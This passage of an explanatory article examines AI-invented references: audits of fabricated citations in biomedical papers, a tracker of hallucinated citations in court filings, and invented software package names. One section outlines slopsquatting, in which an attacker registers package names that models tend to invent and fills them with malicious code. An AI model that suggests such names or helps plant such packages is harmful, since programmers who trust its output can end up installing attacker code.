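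A separate audit covers only biomedicine. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports that Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues checked 97.1 million references in PubMed Central, from papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. They counted a reference as fabricated if its title wasn't in any of four databases, and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The rate stayed at about 4 per 10,000 papers throughout 2023, rose quickly from mid-2024, and reached 51.3 at the end of 2025 and 56.9 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

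Review articles, which doctors use to write treatment guidelines, had a rate of fabricated references 57% higher than other papers. In one urology paper, 18 of the 30 references the team checked were fabricated, and all 18 fit the paper's narrow surgical subject. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers.

Zhao's and Topaz's teams agree on when the rise began but not on its size. Zhao's team estimated twice as many fabricated references in PubMed Central for a single month as Topaz's team found there in more than three years. Papers in the Topaz audit had about 39 references each, so 51.3 fabrications per 10,000 papers is about 0.013% of references, roughly a twentieth of the Zhao team's 0.27%.

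The difference in method probably explains much of the gap between the two totals. Topaz's team counted only references it could individually identify as fabricated, which would miss doubtful cases. Zhao and colleagues attributed the whole increase in unmatched references to language models, which would inflate their estimate if authors also began citing more reports or very recent papers that the databases lacked. They consider their figure a lower limit because they looked only for invented titles and were lenient about spelling. Given the gap, I trust the trend in both studies much more than either total.

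### Court filings

In April 2025, after finding little data on hallucinations in legal work, Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in France, started the tracker that records *Mata v. Avianca*. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, usually fake citations. An accusation by the other side generally isn't enough, but Charlotin includes some decisions where the use of AI was alleged but not confirmed. *Mata* made the problem famous, but the tracker has a few slightly earlier cases, including one from Western Australia in May 2023 in which a man representing himself cited authorities that didn't exist.

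The *AI Hallucination Cases* tracker had 212 cases in July 2025, when Jones (2025) shared it in a mailing-list post of the same name. By 17 May 2026 it had 1,455. The latest count is 2,334, reported on 23 November in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

New cases have fallen during 2026, even though the running total keeps rising. There were 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 with more than five weeks to go. Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better models and tools, and told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

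The decline may be smaller than it looks, because some decisions reach the tracker late. The tracker gained 879 cases between 17 May and 23 November. If the second quarter's cases were spread evenly, only about 700 of those can date from that period, so the rest must be older decisions that Charlotin found later. More cases from the most recent quarters will probably be added too. But the fourth quarter was on course for only about 200 cases, and late additions would have to nearly double that number to match the third quarter.

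People representing themselves accounted for 885 of the 1,492 US cases in the tracker in October 2026, and lawyers for 587, according to Vaquill, which sells legal data. In Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) listed 100 suspected and confirmed cases by the end of October.

None of these counts gives an error rate. Courts don't record how many filings people prepare with AI, and a fake citation that neither the judge nor the other side looks up never enters a tracker. The American figures are higher partly because US court records are easier to search.

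### Packages that do not exist

Programmers rarely write all their code themselves. They also install packages, which are ready-made pieces of code that other people publish in public registries, such as PyPI for the language Python. A package name is a short reference that, like a paper's title, follows familiar conventions but is otherwise arbitrary, so a model may suggest a name that sounds right but doesn't belong to any real package.

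A false package name can do more harm than a false citation because the computer acts on it. If the name doesn't exist, the installation fails and the programmer notices. But anyone can register an unused name. An attacker who learns that models often suggest a particular name can publish malicious code under it and wait for people to install the package, a practice known as slopsquatting. This works because many people use the same model, so a wrong name that it is likely to suggest to one user is probably also likely for others who ask for similar code.

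Checking that a package exists before installing it, as is usually advised, isn't enough. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four names on PyPI that a research paper had given as examples of names invented by models, and all four were there. One was "tabula", which a model may recommend for extracting tables from PDF files. The package of that name formats plain-text tables and had its last release in 2012, while the right one for PDF files is "tabula-py".

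The mistake in this example seems only to waste time, but a malicious package would also have passed the check. The check works better for court decisions, because nobody can add a case to a printed 2019 volume of the *Federal Reporter*. For packages, a programmer also has to confirm that the code does the job and comes from the expected people, for instance by following a link from the project's own documentation.

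When Google Scholar can't match a reference to any document, it may create an entry for the work based only on the papers that cite it. Tay warns in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that this can help an invented paper gain citations and look legitimate, and that chatbots searching the web may also mistake it for a real one. Zhao and colleagues found that the number of such entries had risen steeply since 2024.

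### Why papers got worse while models got better

A model's rate of invention is only one of several things that determine how many false references reach print:

Invented references in print = *N* × *m* × *f* × (1 − *c*)

*N* is the number of references in all papers, *m* is the share supplied by a model, *f* is the share of those that are invented, and *c* is the share of invented references that someone catches before publication. If nobody catches any, and models supply 1% of references and invent 55% of those, as GPT-3.5 did, then 10,000 references include 55 invented ones. If models later supply 20% and invent only 5% of those, the number rises to 100, even though the rate of invention has fallen to one eleventh of what it was.

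There is good evidence that *m* has grown. Zhao and colleagues estimated language model use from the wording of arXiv abstracts, and fields with more signs of it had more invented references (a correlation of 0.44). The same was true of individual papers. This doesn't prove that the chatbot used to polish an abstract also supplied the references. Topaz's team doesn't rule out other causes, such as more activity by paper mills, which are businesses that produce and sell fraudulent papers. But growing use of language models is the simplest explanation for a rise in invented references that appears in all four archives.

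The evidence that *c* is low is even stronger because most invented references got past both arXiv's moderators and journ editors. Experienced professionals miss them too. *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...AI hallucinations* (Hale, 2026) describes a case at one of the world's largest accounting firms. Checking may now improve, at least for preprints, because arXiv has begun to threaten authors with a one-year ban for unchecked AI output, including invented references.

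Timing also explains part of the conflict. Zhao and colleagues' data ends in August 2025, before most of the models that did well in Queen and Zou's tests came out. The biomedical audit runs to February 2026, but a paper typically takes 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, so authors submitted most of its last papers between about June and November 2025. Neither study can show what happened once researchers had the models of 2026. The court figures cover that period and have fallen, which is consistent with better models inventing fewer citations. Lawyers may also have become more careful after seeing others fined.

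The contribution of older and cheaper models is less certain. They invent more references, as the results for Llama and Qwen show, and many people use whichever chatbot is free. But papers seldom state which model an author used, and court records are little better. In Vaquill's count, the tool is named in only 117 of the 587 US cases involving lawyers. About half of those mention ChatGPT or a GPT model, usually without enough detail to tell a 2023 model from a 2026 one.

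Another likely cause is that people use these systems without search, though nobody has measured this directly. Search helps, as the HalluHard results showed, and specialist tools do better still. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, checked 100 references from academic search tools such as Elicit and Consensus. He concluded that these tools almost never invent references, because they retrieve real papers and verify each citation with ordinary code rather than the model.

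However, Zhao and colleagues suggest that the rise from mid-2024 may reflect the arrival of chatbots that search, because these made it easier to generate whole lists of references. Some court cases also involve search. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, November 2026) quotes a Guardian report about a senior prosecutor in England who cited an imaginary precedent, which the newspaper understood had come from an AI answer generated during an internet search. Between 30 and 40 of the US cases in Vaquill's count name a product sold to lawyers, and such products usually search a legal database.

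Some of the later false references may have been copied from earlier papers rather than generated by a chatbot. Researchers often copy references this way, so a work that a model invented in 2024 can appear in a new paper two years later. Zhao and colleagues' method would miss many of these copies because it accepts a title as valid once Google Scholar shows that several papers have cited it.
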